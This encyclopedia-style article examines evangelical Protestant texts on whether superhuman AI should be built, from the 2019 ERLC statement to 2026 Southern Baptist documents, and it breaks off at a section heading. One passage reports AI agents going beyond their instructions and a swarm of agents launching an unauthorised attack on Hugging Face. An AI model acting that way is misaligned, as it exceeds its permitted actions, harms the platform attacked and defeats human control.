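# Evangelical Protestant positions on whether superhuman AI should ever be built

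## Evangelical churches and the question of superhuman AI

Evangelicals are Protestants who stress the authority of the Bible, personal conversion, Christ's atoning death and the duty to spread the faith. In 2019, a Southern Baptist agency published a statement of principles on artificial intelligence. Evangelical churches and leaders, mostly in the United States, have since issued resolutions, statements and open letters on the subject. In most of these texts, they demand that humans stay responsible for what machines do. Some leaders have also called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most or essentially all cognitive tasks, until it is safe. A few believe building it would be wrong in itself.

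### Who evangelicals are

The usual definition of an evangelical comes from the historian David Bebbington. The National Association of Evangelicals' *What is an Evangelical?* lists his four marks as conversionism, biblicism, activism and crucicentrism (a stress on Christ's sacrifice on the cross). The association and Lifeway Research, a Southern Baptist research group, turned these marks into a survey test. Respondents count as evangelical only if they strongly agree with four statements: that the Bible is the highest authority for belief, that it is very important to encourage non-Christians to trust Jesus, that his death is the only sacrifice that could remove the penalty of sin, and that only those who trust in him alone receive salvation.

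The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, instead counts evangelicals mainly by denomination. According to Christianity Today's *Who Are Evangelicals?* (2025), Pew sorts Protestant denominations into evangelical, mainline and Black churches, then asks people whose answers fit no denomination whether they consider themselves born-again or evangelical. Pew therefore counts a Southern Baptist who never goes to church as an evangelical, but not a member of the National Baptists, a Black denomination, even if she would pass the belief test.

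By that method, 23% of US adults are evangelical Protestants, according to the Pew Research Center's *2023-24 U.S. Religious Landscape Study Interactive Database* (2025), and about half of them live in the South. Christianity Today put the total at about 78 million people, which is right only if the same share holds for children, whom the percentage leaves out. The group is less uniform than its reputation suggests. Of its adult members, 28% are not white, 24% are Democrats or lean Democratic, and nearly a quarter seldom or never attend services.

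Nobody speaks for all evangelicals. The National Association of Evangelicals says that "Evangelicalism doesn't have a pope," and when an interviewer asked the preacher Billy Graham in 1987 what the word "evangelical" meant, he replied that he would like to ask somebody that too. Many more evangelicals live outside the United States than in it. Some believers who would fit the definition do not use the name; the St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology cites the many Pentecostals around the world who share evangelical beliefs but do not identify with the movement's Anglo-American past. So a claim about what "evangelicals think" of superintelligence has to start by identifying who wrote a given text, who approved it and whom it commits.

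### Who issues the statements, and with what authority

The Southern Baptist Convention (SBC) is the largest Protestant denomination in the United States. It had 12,331,954 members in 2025, more than 3% fewer than the year before, according to Earls (2026) in *Southern Baptists see attendance and baptism gains amid membership declines*. Its churches govern themselves and send delegates, called messengers, to an annual meeting, where they vote on resolutions. The SBC's *Resolutions* page defines a resolution as "an expression of opinion or concern" and contrasts it with a motion, which calls for action.

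Baptists differ a little on how much weight such an opinion carries. Richard Land, who led the SBC's ethics agency from 1988 to 2013, wrote in The Christian Post's *Southern Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023) that resolutions do not bind the conscience of any Southern Baptist person or body. But he called them a serious indicator of the denomination's consensus at a given time. The Alabama Baptist State Board of Missions' *Four Key Facts about Resolutions Adopted by Convention Meetings* is more cautious, stating that a resolution represents only the messengers who were in the room and that news media often mistake it for the voice of all Southern Baptists.

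About 12,800 messengers attended the Southern Baptist Convention's 2023 meeting, which adopted a resolution on AI. They were roughly one in a thousand of the convention's 13.23 million members. Because their churches chose to send them, a lopsided vote among them is fair evidence of what active Southern Baptists will accept, but it is weak evidence of how much the ordinary member has thought about the matter.

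Later messengers also cannot rescind a resolution, as The Baptist Paper's *How SBC resolutions work* (2021) explains, though they can pass a new one that renounces the old opinion. The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical network, gives the example of 1995, when messengers apologised for the SBC's earlier support of slavery and segregation. An SBC resolution on AI therefore records the opinion of messengers in the year it passed, which later messengers may not share.

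The Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the SBC's agency for ethics and public policy, published the 2019 statement. Under the ministry statement the SBC approved in 1997, the ERLC helps churches apply biblical teaching to moral questions and represents the SBC's ethical positions to the public and public officials. The agency backs its statements with staff, expertise and access to politicians, but a statement has the messengers' endorsement only if they vote to adopt it.

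That gap has caused trouble. WORLD's *Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission survives SBC vote* (2025) reported that about 43% of the messengers voting on the question in June 2025 wanted to abolish the ERLC. The agency's trustees responded in January 2026 with a statement on its future work. Reed's *ERLC trustees approve statement guiding next president* (2026) reports that they want the agency to base its positions on the Bible, the SBC's confession of faith and resolutions passed by messengers, and to avoid controversies where Southern Baptists lack broad agreement. Evan Lenow became president on those terms on 1 June 2026. Resolutions do not bind churches, but they can still guide the ERLC's lobbying in Washington. An ERLC president who wanted to campaign against superintelligence would therefore look first for a resolution supporting that position.

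The Assemblies of God is a Pentecostal denomination, meaning it stresses the present work of the Holy Spirit in gifts such as healing and speaking in tongues. It reports more than 13,000 US congregations and over three million adherents. The Assemblies of God's *Business Sessions Begin with Key Elections and Reports* (2025) records that the voting members of its General Council re-elected Doug Clay as general superintendent in August 2025. The denomination has a more formal process for adopting official views than the SBC's resolutions. When a controversial issue calls for a statement, it commissions a study, and a body called the General Presbytery approves the resulting position paper. A remark on AI by the general superintendent is therefore not a position of the denomination. The General Presbytery approved five position papers in August 2025, on subjects ranging from citizenship to modern-day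 prophecy, but none was about AI, judging by the titles in Influence's *New and Revised Position Papers* (2025).

The National Association of Evangelicals (NAE) links 40 denominations with thousands of churches, schools and nonprofits. About 1,000 leaders founded it in 1942 as a middle way between fundamentalist and progressive Protestants, and it describes itself as the most representative agency of American evangelicals. Walter Kim has been its president since January 2020. The NAE sometimes acts as a body, as when it joined other faith leaders in asking Congress not to stop the states from regulating AI. At other times its president signs documents under his own name, which is separate from the NAE acting as a body.

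The Congress of Christian Leaders is a network of leaders and organisations, not a denomination. Samuel Rodriguez, president of the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, and Johnnie Moore, a public relations executive, founded it while both were informal advisers to the first Trump administration. Moore said in The Christian Post's *Sam Rodriguez, Johnnie Moore Launch New 'Congress of Christian Leaders'* that it would not be exclusively for evangelicals or compete with the National Association of Evangelicals (NAE), on whose board both men then sat.

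Johnnie Moore is easily confused with Russell Moore, since both are prominent evangelicals with a Baptist background and both have taken a public interest in AI. Russell Moore was president of the ERLC for eight years, a position Johnnie Moore never held. Russell Moore then edited the magazine Christianity Today from 2022 to 2025, and Christianity Today's *Marvin Olasky Officially Named Editor in Chief* lists his present role there as editor at-large and columnist.

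Unlike a church vote, an open letter commits only those who sign it. The title printed after a name identifies the person, but does not commit the members of that person's church unless the organisation has also signed. Still, a president or a senator may pay more attention to a page of well-known names than to a resolution that thousands of messengers passed.

Even the formal texts cover only part of the movement. The SBC and the Assemblies of God together have about 15 million members and adherents, a fifth of Christianity Today's figure of 78 million evangelicals. Many of the rest belong to nondenominational congregations, which have no national meeting that could vote on a statement.

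### Superintelligence and tool AI

Two definitions of superintelligence are in use, both from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against the largest risks of AI. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, describes it as AI that can outperform all humans "at most cognitive tasks". The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is stricter, requiring this at "essentially all cognitive tasks". A machine that beat every human at science, strategy and programming but wrote worse sermons than some pastors might meet only the first definition. The difference seldom matters for the arguments here, and "superhuman AI" means the same thing as superintelligence. Both definitions concern performance and don't require the machine to be conscious or have a soul, so a theologian's certainty that no machine could have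 a soul does not settle whether superhuman AI should be built.

Tool AI is AI that people build for particular, limited jobs and keep under human direction. It may be far better than any human at its job, as chess programs have been for decades. Hardin contrasts superintelligence with controllable tools that solve specific problems in health, energy and education.

By late 2026 this is a practical question. AI systems now work as agents, pursuing a goal through many steps on a computer, alone or in groups. They can complete long tasks, such as writing software, with little human help, but they sometimes go beyond their instructions. Evangelicals Now, the British newspaper that published *AI takeover*, reported in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents had launched an unauthorised attack in July on Hugging Face, a platform for AI development. It also reported that a leading researcher at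 Anthropic, one of the main AI companies, saw a more than ten per cent chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade.

### The doctrines behind the arguments

Evangelicals draw on a few biblical teachings when they argue about AI, most often the doctrine of the image of God. In Genesis 1, God makes human beings, male and female, in his own image. Christians conclude that every person has a God-given standing that no other creature or artefact shares.

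Christians disagree about what the image of God consists in, and AI makes the disagreement matter. Many have located it in reason, but Russell Moore (2025) argues in *Moore to the Point 9-3-25* that this is a mistake. He says intelligence was never exclusive to humans, since the Bible describes the serpent in Eden as crafty and refers to the Devil's schemes, and that the New Testament defines the image as a person, Jesus. A machine that outthinks everyone looks like a rival if the image is reason, but takes nothing away from human dignity if Moore is right. On either view, the doctrine offers more guidance on how people must be treated than on which machines may exist.

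Dominion is the charge, also in Genesis 1, that humans govern and care for the rest of creation. Politicians have invoked it too. The Christian Post's *Gov. Wes Moore frames AI fears in 'biblical terms'* (2026) reported the Maryland governor's view that God gave dominion to humanity and not to robots, and that many people dislike AI because it represents a loss of control. The doctrine can be a reason not to build superhuman AI, since handing the government of the world to a machine would look like abandoning the charge. But it can also be a reason to build, since making powerful tools is one way humans have always carried out that charge.

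Providence is the doctrine that God governs all events, including the course of technology. The SBC's confession, reproduced in Bible Researcher's *Statement of Faith* (2000), describes God as reigning over "the flow of the stream of human history". A believer in providence cannot think that a machine might take control of the world from God, but the doctrine does not rule out disaster. Believers hold that God also governed the centuries in which plague and war killed millions, and few of them would treat God's rule as a reason to neglect medicine.

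Idolatry means giving something else the worship or ultimate trust that belongs to God. Isaiah 44 mocks a man who cuts down a tree, cooks his dinner over half of it and bows down to the other half. The fault lies in the man's worship, not in the wood. A critic who calls AI an idol may therefore be condemning only the way people trust it, or may be claiming that the whole project of superintelligence is an attempt to manufacture a god. The second charge is much more serious and needs an argument about what the builders intend.

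In the Genesis 11 story of the Tower of Babel, people who share one language start to build a city and a tower that will reach the heavens, to make a name for themselves and avoid being scattered. God confuses their language, and the building stops. Preachers commonly read the story as a warning against pride. It appeals to critics of superintelligence because God steps in before the builders finish. It is hard for engineers to apply as a rule because the Bible contains no general objection to towers or cities, so readers still have to decide what distinguishes a project like Babel from one like a hospital.

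### Accountability, control and four answers

Accountability means that some human being must answer, to God and to others, for what a machine does. Control means that human beings can direct, correct or stop it. Suppose a bank lets an AI system trade with its money and names an officer to answer for the results. If the system sells everything in four seconds, before she can switch it off, she is accountable for the sale even though she could not control it. Much of the evangelical debate is about whether a demand for accountability also implies a demand for control, because someone might be accountable for a superintelligence that nobody could stop.

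Evangelicals have given four answers to whether anyone should build superhuman AI. The most common is to require that the people who make and use AI be accountable for it, however powerful it is. This requirement alone does not settle whether a particular machine should exist.

Another answer is a conditional prohibition on superintelligence. Walter Kim and Johnnie Moore both signed a call for a ban that would last until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. Permanent refusal is the stronger position that nobody should ever build superintelligence, even if people could control it. Supporters of both positions want the same law today, but they would disagree if engineers proved that they had solved the problem of control. Anyone who still objected then would need a reason that safety research can't address, such as one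 based on idolatry or dominion.

The remaining answer is that no ban is needed. Someone may hold this view because they doubt that superintelligence is possible, expect a ban to do more harm than superintelligence would, or trust that ordinary law and Christian engagement with the industry will be enough. They can still support strict rules on particular uses of AI and firmly demand accountability.

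## The 2019 Southern Baptist-led statement of principles

On 11 April 2019, the ERLC released "Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles" in Washington, an early and detailed evangelical demand that people answer for what machines do. Its signers, mostly pastors, professors and heads of Christian organisations, expected machines to far surpass many human abilities and insisted that humans would remain responsible for them. They did not ask anyone to stop building such machines or to slow down.

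### How the ERLC produced it

On the day of release, Russell Moore, then the agency's president, explained his reasons in WORLD's *Artificial intelligence and human dignity*. He said that talk of a new technology sounds like frightening science fiction before it is common, and that people stop thinking of it in moral terms once everyone has it. He wanted churches to think about AI before that happened.

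Jason Thacker, the ERLC's creative director, led the project. The work took nine months, according to Joe Carter, a Gospel Coalition editor whose article reappeared as Evangel's *Artificial Intelligence Christian Concerns Over Life Altering Technology* (2022). When NC Family asked Thacker why the agency had felt the need for a statement, he brought up Google's decision the year before to drop Project Maven, a military AI program.

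Accounts differ on who wrote the statement. Word&Way's *Evangelicals Issue Principles on Benefits, Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) credits Thacker with developing the five-page text, helped by experts in theology, technology, law and medicine. Smeltzer (2022), in *A Christian Ethic for AI*, an honours thesis at Baylor University, attributes it to the ERLC's Research Institute. The thesis reports that almost three-quarters of the institute's fellows worked at Baptist seminaries, universities or churches, and only one worked explicitly in technology. These figures cover every fellow, but there is no sign that all of them helped draft the statement.

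About 65 people endorsed the statement at first, according to Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019), and Smeltzer later counted 73 signatories. They included the SBC's president, J.D. Greear, the theologians Wayne Grudem and Michael Horton, and Christianity Today's editor in chief, Mark Galli. *ERLC's AI statement voices hope, concern* (Strode, 2019) also lists Jim Daly of the family ministry Focus on the Family, Gabriel Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition, and Tripp Parker, a senior manager at Amazon.

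By Smeltzer's count, 12 of the 73 people on the list worked at seminaries that the SBC helps to fund, 11 were pastors of SBC-affiliated churches and seven worked for the ERLC. These 30 people had direct ties to the denomination, and others taught at Baptist colleges. The SBC's messengers, however, did not adopt a text on AI until 2023.

### Affirmations and denials

The ERLC's *The Work of Our Hands*, a 2025 guide for churches, reprints the whole statement. The statement has a preamble followed by twelve articles, each with a paragraph beginning "We affirm", another beginning "We deny" and a list of Bible passages.

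The denial in each article usually limits the affirmation. In Article 9, for example, the signers affirm that AI has legitimate uses in policing and surveillance, then condemn its use to suppress free expression. They leave open anything they neither affirm nor deny.

The signers use "We deny" both to reject practices, such as using AI to violate human rights, and to reject predictions, such as that AI will ever equal a human being in worth. The difference matters for superhuman AI because people who believe something can't happen have no reason to forbid it.

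Half of the articles, those on medicine, bias, sexuality, work, data and security, have little to do with superhuman AI. In them, the signers welcome better diagnosis and treatment, want continual human oversight to reduce bias, and condemn the use of AI for sexual purposes. They also warn against using AI to move towards lives of pure leisure and hold that consent alone does not justify every use of personal data.

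### Dominion, responsibility and government

Article 1 starts from the belief that humans are made in the image of God. The signers deny that any technology "should ever be used to usurp or subvert" the dominion God entrusted to humanity alone. This is the closest the statement comes to objecting to superintelligence. A company that built a machine to rule the world in place of people would plainly violate this article.

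But the phrase "be used" implies that someone is using the machine. If a company built a superintelligence to cure cancer and then lost control of it, humans would lose their dominion even though the company had not used the machine to usurp it. Whether Article 1 condemns that company depends on how broadly a reader interprets "used".

In Article 2, the signers view building AI favorably. They describe it as a demonstration of human creativity, and they describe using AI in line with God's moral will as obedience to the command to steward creation. They also deny that using AI is morally neutral, or that AI deserves anyone's hope, worship or love.

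At the launch, Thacker illustrated the danger with the golden calf, the idol in Exodus. Word&Way reported him as saying that people who don't think about what they are creating with AI will fall for the same temptation to worship the creation instead of the creator. But Strode reported that he also said scripture never condemns a tool as evil and that the evil lies in human beings. These remarks are consistent if the moral question is always what people do with AI and how much they trust it. On that view, it is hard to see how building a machine could be wrong regardless of its makers' intentions.

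Article 3 contains the main demand for accountability. The signers welcome AI as an aid to moral decisions because it often processes data better than humans can. But they hold that technology cannot be a moral agent, and they deny that humans "can or should" cede their responsibility to any AI that will ever be created.

"Can" and "should" are separate claims in the article. If humans cannot cede responsibility, then a general who lets a machine choose his targets is still responsible for the deaths, even if his orders leave the decision to the machine. If they should not cede it, he also does wrong by trying. The word "ever" extends both claims to machines much more intelligent than their makers. But the article does not require that anyone be able to overrule the machine.

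Article 10 of the statement, on war, requires human oversight or review of any lethal action that AI carries out or substantially enables. It also requires legitimate authorities to continually review military AI, including the data behind it. According to the article, human agents bear full moral responsibility for what these systems do and cannot delegate culpability in war to a machine.

Article 10 is as close as the signers came to requiring control as well as accountability. The requirement is loose, since an army could examine each strike the next morning and call that a "review". It is also narrow, because outside war the signers asked for similar oversight only of bias. Article 10 would not require a human supervisor for a system that ran a country's power grid.

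In Article 11, which deals with government, the signers deny that anyone should delegate governing authority to AI, "even in a highly advanced state", because God granted that authority to human beings alone. By this argument, even a machine that could write better laws than any parliament should not be given the authority to govern.

The signers limited the jobs that people may give to AI but not how capable it may become, and they did not discuss a machine that took power without anyone handing it over. They also affirmed that the public has a role in shaping AI policy and that these decisions should not be left to the technology's developers. An evangelical who wanted public consent before anyone built superintelligence could appeal to that affirmation, though the signers did not propose such a requirement.

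### The machines that Article 12 expects

In the last article, on the future of AI, the signers affirm that people will continue to develop AI in ways nobody can yet imagine, "including AI that will far surpass many human abilities". Surpassing many human abilities falls short of superintelligence, but the signers did not assume that AI would stay weak.

The signers respond to this prospect by asserting that AI will never make people more or less human and will never have the value of a being made in God's image. They believe that God alone can create life and that nothing humans make will supplant humanity as his image bearers, so they "do not fear what is to come". They ask the church to proclaim human dignity and call for the humane use of AI. They propose no limit on what AI may be able to do and no test that it must pass before anyone builds it.

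These claims address the worry that people will come to see themselves as inferior computers. Moore told WORLD that transhumanists, who want to improve on humanity with technology, hope for something like eternal life by downloading consciousness. He argued that machines would not make humanity obsolete and that technology could not cure sin and death. A firm doctrine of human worth is a good defence against this worry, but it gives no protection against a machine with dangerous capabilities, which could do great harm even if it had no dignity.

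### Critics and replies

Joshua Swamidass, an evangelical scientist who uses machine learning in biology and medicine, criticised the statement in the Wall Street Journal in 2019. He wrote that almost none of the signers had expertise in AI and that the statement often read as if nobody had consulted AI scientists. He compared it unfavourably with the Lausanne Covenant of 1974, an evangelical declaration that 2,300 delegates from 150 countries adopted after an open drafting process.

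The software engineer Jonathan Bartlett replied in Mind Matters' *A Critic of the Evangelical Statement on AI Misunderstands the Issues*. He argued that the signers didn't need much technical expertise because they had said almost nothing about the technology. In his view, they had restated what Christians already believed about the natures of humans and machines, a subject on which theologians are the experts. This is a fair defence of Articles 1 and 3, but it works less well for the articles on data and war, where the signers told researchers and armies what to do.

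As an example, Swamidass cited Article 8, in which the signers call informed consent "requisite" for the use of personal data. Ethics rules allow researchers to waive consent in many important medical studies, and he warned that a religious rule without that exception could obstruct work that saves lives. Bartlett did not answer this objection. The article's wording supports Swamidass, though the signers mentioned consent only while arguing that it isn't enough.

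The two men argued most directly about self-driving cars. A Tesla may have to either swerve, endangering its passengers, or hit a pedestrian. Swamidass thought the signers seemed to oppose letting a machine make that choice, and that their view could lead to needless bans on life-saving technology. Bartlett answered that the signers were assigning blame, since programmers remain responsible for how a car behaves whether they decide it in advance or leave the decision to huge quantities of data.

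Bartlett has the better reading of Article 3, although the wording makes Swamidass's reading understandable. The signers welcome AI that will "inform and aid" moral decisions, and a self-driving car that swerves does more than inform a decision. But if Bartlett is right, the article lets people hand almost any decision to a machine, including decisions they could not have predicted, as long as some human takes the blame.

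Swamidass also objected to the statement's sentence that God alone has the power to create life, which he took to mean that artificial minds are "either impossible or immoral". He wanted the signers to encourage scientific inquiry instead. His companion note, *Bring The Questions of Artificial Intelligence* (Swamidass 2019), called the possibility of artificial minds a mystery. The statement leans towards "impossible", because Article 12 is about what will never happen. That would explain why the signers saw no need to forbid making an artificial person. The same reasoning would not apply to superintelligence, which depends only on performance.

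Some supporters of the statement also criticized it. Parker had reviewed it before publication and signed it, yet he told Christianity Today that it was somewhat "anemic" on how sin affects the development of AI. In Article 2, the signers devote half a sentence to the Fall, the Christian teaching that human sin has damaged all of creation, before returning to the good that technology can do. If sin distorts the building of AI as well as its use, the builders' ambitions need watching too, a point Southern Baptist messengers made in their 2023 resolution. Parker also wanted a more positive vision of what AI could do for society.

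David Brenner, a lawyer and a founding member of the group AI and Faith, praised the statement as "a pioneering move" but found it stronger on theology than on the practical problems of new technology. Article 10 supports this criticism, since it leaves commanders to decide what counts as oversight. Christopher Benek, a Presbyterian pastor, also wanted more input from technologists. In The Christian Post's *Evangelicals unveil statement on artificial intelligence, say the Church needs to engage*, he warned that automation could put 11 to 22% of Americans out of work by 2030, and that the resulting fall in giving could close half of the country's churches. The signers had asked churches to care for people who lose their jobs, but had not considered that the churches themselves might close.

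Thacker answered the critics in the ERLC's *Nine months later*. He reported that the statement had drawn more than 80 mentions in major media outlets and that university professors had assigned it to their students. He said that most of the critical feedback was about issues the drafters had not addressed directly because they wanted to keep the document short. He also said its narrow theology was "by design", because the ERLC had never claimed to speak for all evangelicals. His reply adequately answers the comparison with Lausanne but not Swamidass's complaint about expertise, since a short statement by a few people can still draw on scientists.

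### Permission, or a question not yet asked

The statement's lack of a limit on building powerful AI is more noticeable in 2026 than it was in 2019. The omission could mean that the signers thought building such AI was permissible. They praised the development of AI, told Christians not to fear any technological development, and directed most of their warnings at how people use it. They were also willing to object to development itself. In Article 6 they deny that sexual pleasure justifies "the development or use of AI", but they wrote nothing comparable about machines that outdo humans.

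Taylor Barkley of the libertarian Charles Koch Institute, a guest at the launch, took the statement as permissive. He favours "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to try new technologies without asking for approval. Word&Way reported that he appreciated the effort to reduce fear of the future and thought people should deal with concerns as they arise.

The evidence suggests that the signers had not yet considered whether superhuman AI should be built. According to the ERLC's explainer, published with the statement, general AI (a machine able to perform many or all of the intellectual tasks a human can) did not exist. Evangel's reprint of Carter's article adds that nobody knew whether it was possible, though many researchers had made it their ultimate goal. The ERLC's examples of AI and ethics were about self-driving cars. In the ERLC's later assessment, Thacker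 listed advanced general AI among the issues that were "not pressing yet" and said that the drafters had wanted to give Christians categories for thinking about such issues when they arose.

When The Christian Post asked Moore about transhumanism, he said he was worried about augmented reality and sex robots, but not about the idea of machines replicating consciousness. Richard Land, who signed as president of Southern Evangelical Seminary, called the statement "an excellent starting point" and "a roadmap to begin the journey", which suggests he did not see it as a settled answer.

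Swamidass feared that the signers had restricted too much, Parker wanted more hope, and Benek wanted more attention to jobs. None of them objected that the signers had set no limit on building machines more capable than people. If critics who worked with AI did not raise the matter in 2019, the pastors and theologians who largely wrote the text may not have considered it either, so their silence is weak evidence of what they would have said.

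The signers had considered whether an advanced machine could be a person or share in God's image, but not yet whether humans could keep control of it, or whether anyone should build it if they could not. Their silence on those questions therefore probably does not amount to permission to build a machine that nobody could stop. A signer could later have supported or opposed a ban on superintelligence without contradicting the 2019 text.

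## Denominational resolutions and statements from 2023 to 2026

Southern Baptist messengers voted on AI for the first time in June 2023. Over the next three years, Southern Baptist leaders and several other church bodies produced texts, mostly about how Christians should use AI. The Southern Baptists did not ask for a ban on superintelligence in any of these texts. Alabama Baptists came closest in November 2026, when they asked that AI not develop faster than people can understand, test and govern it.

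### The Southern Baptist resolution of 2023

The SBC's messengers adopted "On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies" in New Orleans on 13 June 2023. Generative AI programs such as ChatGPT, which produce text or images on request, had become popular about six months earlier. Kristen Ferguson, a seminary professor and vice chair of the committee that prepared the resolutions, said this popularity had convinced the committee it was time to act (Biblical Recorder, 2023). Jason Thacker, who had led the 2019 project and advised the committee, said that until the previous eight or nine months most people had treated AI as a distant issue they might have to deal with one day.

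Southern Baptists submitted 23 proposals that year, and the committee brought nine resolutions to a vote. Perry (2023), in *SBC passes resolutions on the Great Commission work of women*, reports that of the six passed that afternoon, only the one on the office of pastor drew significant discussion. The debate therefore offers little evidence of how messengers understood the AI resolution. David Sons, the committee's chair, told them that the best resolutions "state Southern Baptist opinion and not shape" it. A committee that followed this rule would have been unlikely to propose a limit on superintelligence in 2023, because few Southern Baptists had an opinion about it yet.

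The Southern Baptist Convention's resolution *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies* has nine "whereas" clauses, which give the messengers' reasons, and seven "resolved" clauses, which give their opinions and requests. The messengers begin by crediting God with the gifts that let people make technology, which people can use to love God and their neighbours. They hold that tools reflect particular values and shape their users, but that humans alone bear moral responsibility "for their development and use". This responsibility falls on the people who build the tools as well as those who use them.

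The messengers also wrote that the Fall has damaged all of creation, including the development of these tools. This partly answers Tripp Parker's complaint that the 2019 signers had been weak on sin. The messengers said that people often develop technology merely for profit, efficiency and productivity, at a grave cost to human dignity, but they did not blame any company by name.

The messengers came closest to addressing superhuman AI when they forecast that new technologies would take over tasks once reserved for humanity and "even surpass human ability in particular ways". The 2019 statement had gone further, predicting that AI would far surpass many human abilities. Although the messengers voted after ChatGPT had made AI a public issue, good tool AI would be enough to fulfill their forecast, since even a pocket calculator surpasses human ability in a particular way.

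They also held that being human is a status God grants, whatever machines can do, and rejected the idea that it depends on a person's abilities.

### What the messengers asked for

The messengers resolved to approach AI from "eschatological hope", meaning confidence in how God will bring history to its end, "rather than uncritical embrace or fearful rejection". They affirmed that the Bible is sufficient for any ethical question AI may raise and that human dignity must be central to any rules for its use. They encouraged users to be honest and transparent, and never to exploit these tools for unjust gain or "the accumulation of power".

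The messengers addressed governments and developers in a single clause, asking leaders in government, business and civic life to show "the utmost care and discernment" when they build, maintain, regulate or use AI. The messengers thus accepted that companies would go on building AI and that governments would regulate it. They proposed no particular law, regulator or test.

The resolution does not limit what anyone may build. A supporter of a ban could reasonably argue that "utmost care" rules out a machine its makers cannot control, but a developer who expected to keep control could accept the same words and carry on. The messengers directed their warning about accumulating power at people who "employ these tools", and they only "encourage" such people to behave well. The warning therefore does not forbid a company or a state to build superintelligence in order to dominate its rivals, and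 a laboratory that built the same machine to cure diseases would not go against it.

Messengers do use resolutions to ask for legal prohibitions. In a 2026 resolution on assisted suicide, they called on federal, state and local governments to resist efforts to legalise or expand the practice. They therefore chose to make a mild request about AI when they could have made a stronger one in a resolution. That choice may reflect how little time they had had to think about the subject.

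Two phrases in the 2023 text could help opposite sides in a debate about superintelligence. Opponents of a ban can point to "fearful rejection", although rejecting one kind of AI and welcoming the rest is hardly rejecting AI out of fear. Supporters of a ban can point to the clause in which messengers say that Christians must shape new technologies "proactively" rather than wait until the effects have reached their churches and communities. If superintelligence might escape human control soon after it was built, the only time to shape it would be beforehand. But shaping a technology is different from stopping it, and the messengers did not mention stopping any technology.

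The 2023 resolution ends by confessing that God alone can create life, that he will bring the world to its end in his own time and way, and that no technology "will ever be able to usurp the sovereignty and power of God". The 2019 statement also used the word "usurp", but in a rule that no one should ever use technology to overturn human dominion. The resolution leaves out that rule, which people could break, and instead makes a prediction about God that no one could disprove or violate. On this point, it therefore gives opponents of superintelligence less support than the 2019 statement does.

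The ERLC welcomed the vote. A spokesperson said the SBC was the first national denomination to pass a definitive statement on the ethics of AI (McWhorter, 2023, *SBC messengers adopt 'historic' resolution on the ethics of AI*). Brent Leatherwood, then the agency's president, said the resolution would become the cornerstone of its advocacy on the issue. Alford (2023), in *SBC becomes first major denomination to pass resolution on artificial intelligence*, also expected it to guide the denomination's lobbyists and church leaders.

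Richard Land, who held Leatherwood's post two leaders before him, described AI's danger in stronger terms than the messengers had. In The Christian Post, he recommended the resolution to "every serious human inhabitant of the planet" and described AI as full of both "profound promise" and "lethal danger". The messengers had written only that AI "may also have dangerous and dehumanizing outcomes" if people used it without godly wisdom.

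### The national meetings since 2023

Southern Baptist Convention messengers adopted nothing on AI at their June 2026 meeting in Orlando. The convention's *Proposed Resolutions* for that meeting contains eleven texts on subjects including immigration, antisemitism and political violence. The closest to AI is about the importance of physically gathering as a church "in a Digital Age". In it, the messengers accept digital tools as aids to ministry but insist that a church must meet in person and that nobody should administer baptism or the Lord's Supper virtually.

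This silence is weak evidence of what Southern Baptists wanted. *Relevance of SBC resolutions endures, committee says at press conference* (Roach, 2026) reports that Southern Baptists submitted more than 40 resolutions and that the committee drew on 18 of them to write the eleven. Messengers can amend the committee's texts, and in Orlando they added a passage about hell and salvation to the assisted suicide resolution, according to Biblical Recorder's *America 250, immigration, assisted suicide among issues addressed in SBC resolutions* (2026). Introducing a new subject from the floor is harder. Two messengers tried in 2023, and neither won enough votes to have a proposal considered.

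The 2024 and 2025 meetings probably passed nothing on AI either. In 2026, Southern Baptist leaders and journalists who listed the denomination's texts on AI named the 2019 statement and the 2023 resolution, but nothing from 2024 or 2025. The ERLC listed the same two texts as forerunners of its 2025 guide for churches.

Evan Lenow's trustees want the ERLC to base its positions partly on resolutions, and he apparently has one national resolution on AI to work from. It dates from a time when most people knew AI only as a chatbot. It gives him good grounds to lobby for careful regulation but no clear grounds to lobby for a ban on superintelligence.

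### The Brentwood Statement

On 8 June 2026, the day before the Orlando meeting opened, Southern Baptist leaders released a statement on AI in Christian ministry. Lifeway Christian Resources, the SBC's publishing agency, had brought pastors, professors and representatives of SBC bodies to its headquarters in Brentwood, Tennessee, on 10 April to work on it. Thacker was again the main drafter. By then he taught ethics at Southern Seminary and directed the ERLC's Research Institute, according to The Baptist Paper's *New ministry statement on AI released for Baptist pastors, ministers* (2026).

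Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026) has wide institutional support. Lifeway invited representatives of every SBC entity, and the text ends by thanking the heads of Lifeway, the ERLC, the SBC's Executive Committee, the financial services agency GuideStone and all six seminaries, but not the presidents of the two mission boards. Messengers did not vote on the statement, so it carries the authority of the leaders who supported it, not that of the convention.

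The drafters wrote for ministers, and nearly all their advice is about ministers' work. They say pastors may use AI carefully for research or editing, but it cannot replace studying and preparing a sermon. Pastors should tell colleagues and congregations how they use AI, check its output and never present AI-generated work as their own. AI should never replace counselling or personal discipleship, and nobody should present it as a substitute for a missionary. The drafters also urge great caution about entering church members' personal data into AI systems.

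The drafters did not discuss superintelligence. They observed that AI was changing the world so fast that many people felt "overwhelmed and fearful", and they urged ministers to slow down and ask whether they should use a technology as well as whether they can. They put this question only to people who use AI in churches, not to the companies that build it. On the wider future, they trusted that God is in control of the development of AI and that nothing people create will surprise him.

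The Brentwood Statement, which the leaders of most SBC institutions issued jointly in 2026, is narrower than the 2019 statement and does not address whether superhuman AI should be built. The 2019 statement used the word "subvert" about humanity's dominion over creation, while the Brentwood Statement says nobody should use AI "to subvert the God-given responsibilities of the Christian minister". Thacker led the work on both documents. The change probably reflects the new audience, since a guide to preaching and pastoral care has little reason to discuss who governs the earth, and it would be unfair to take it as a verdict on superintelligence.

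### Alabama Baptists and the rate of development

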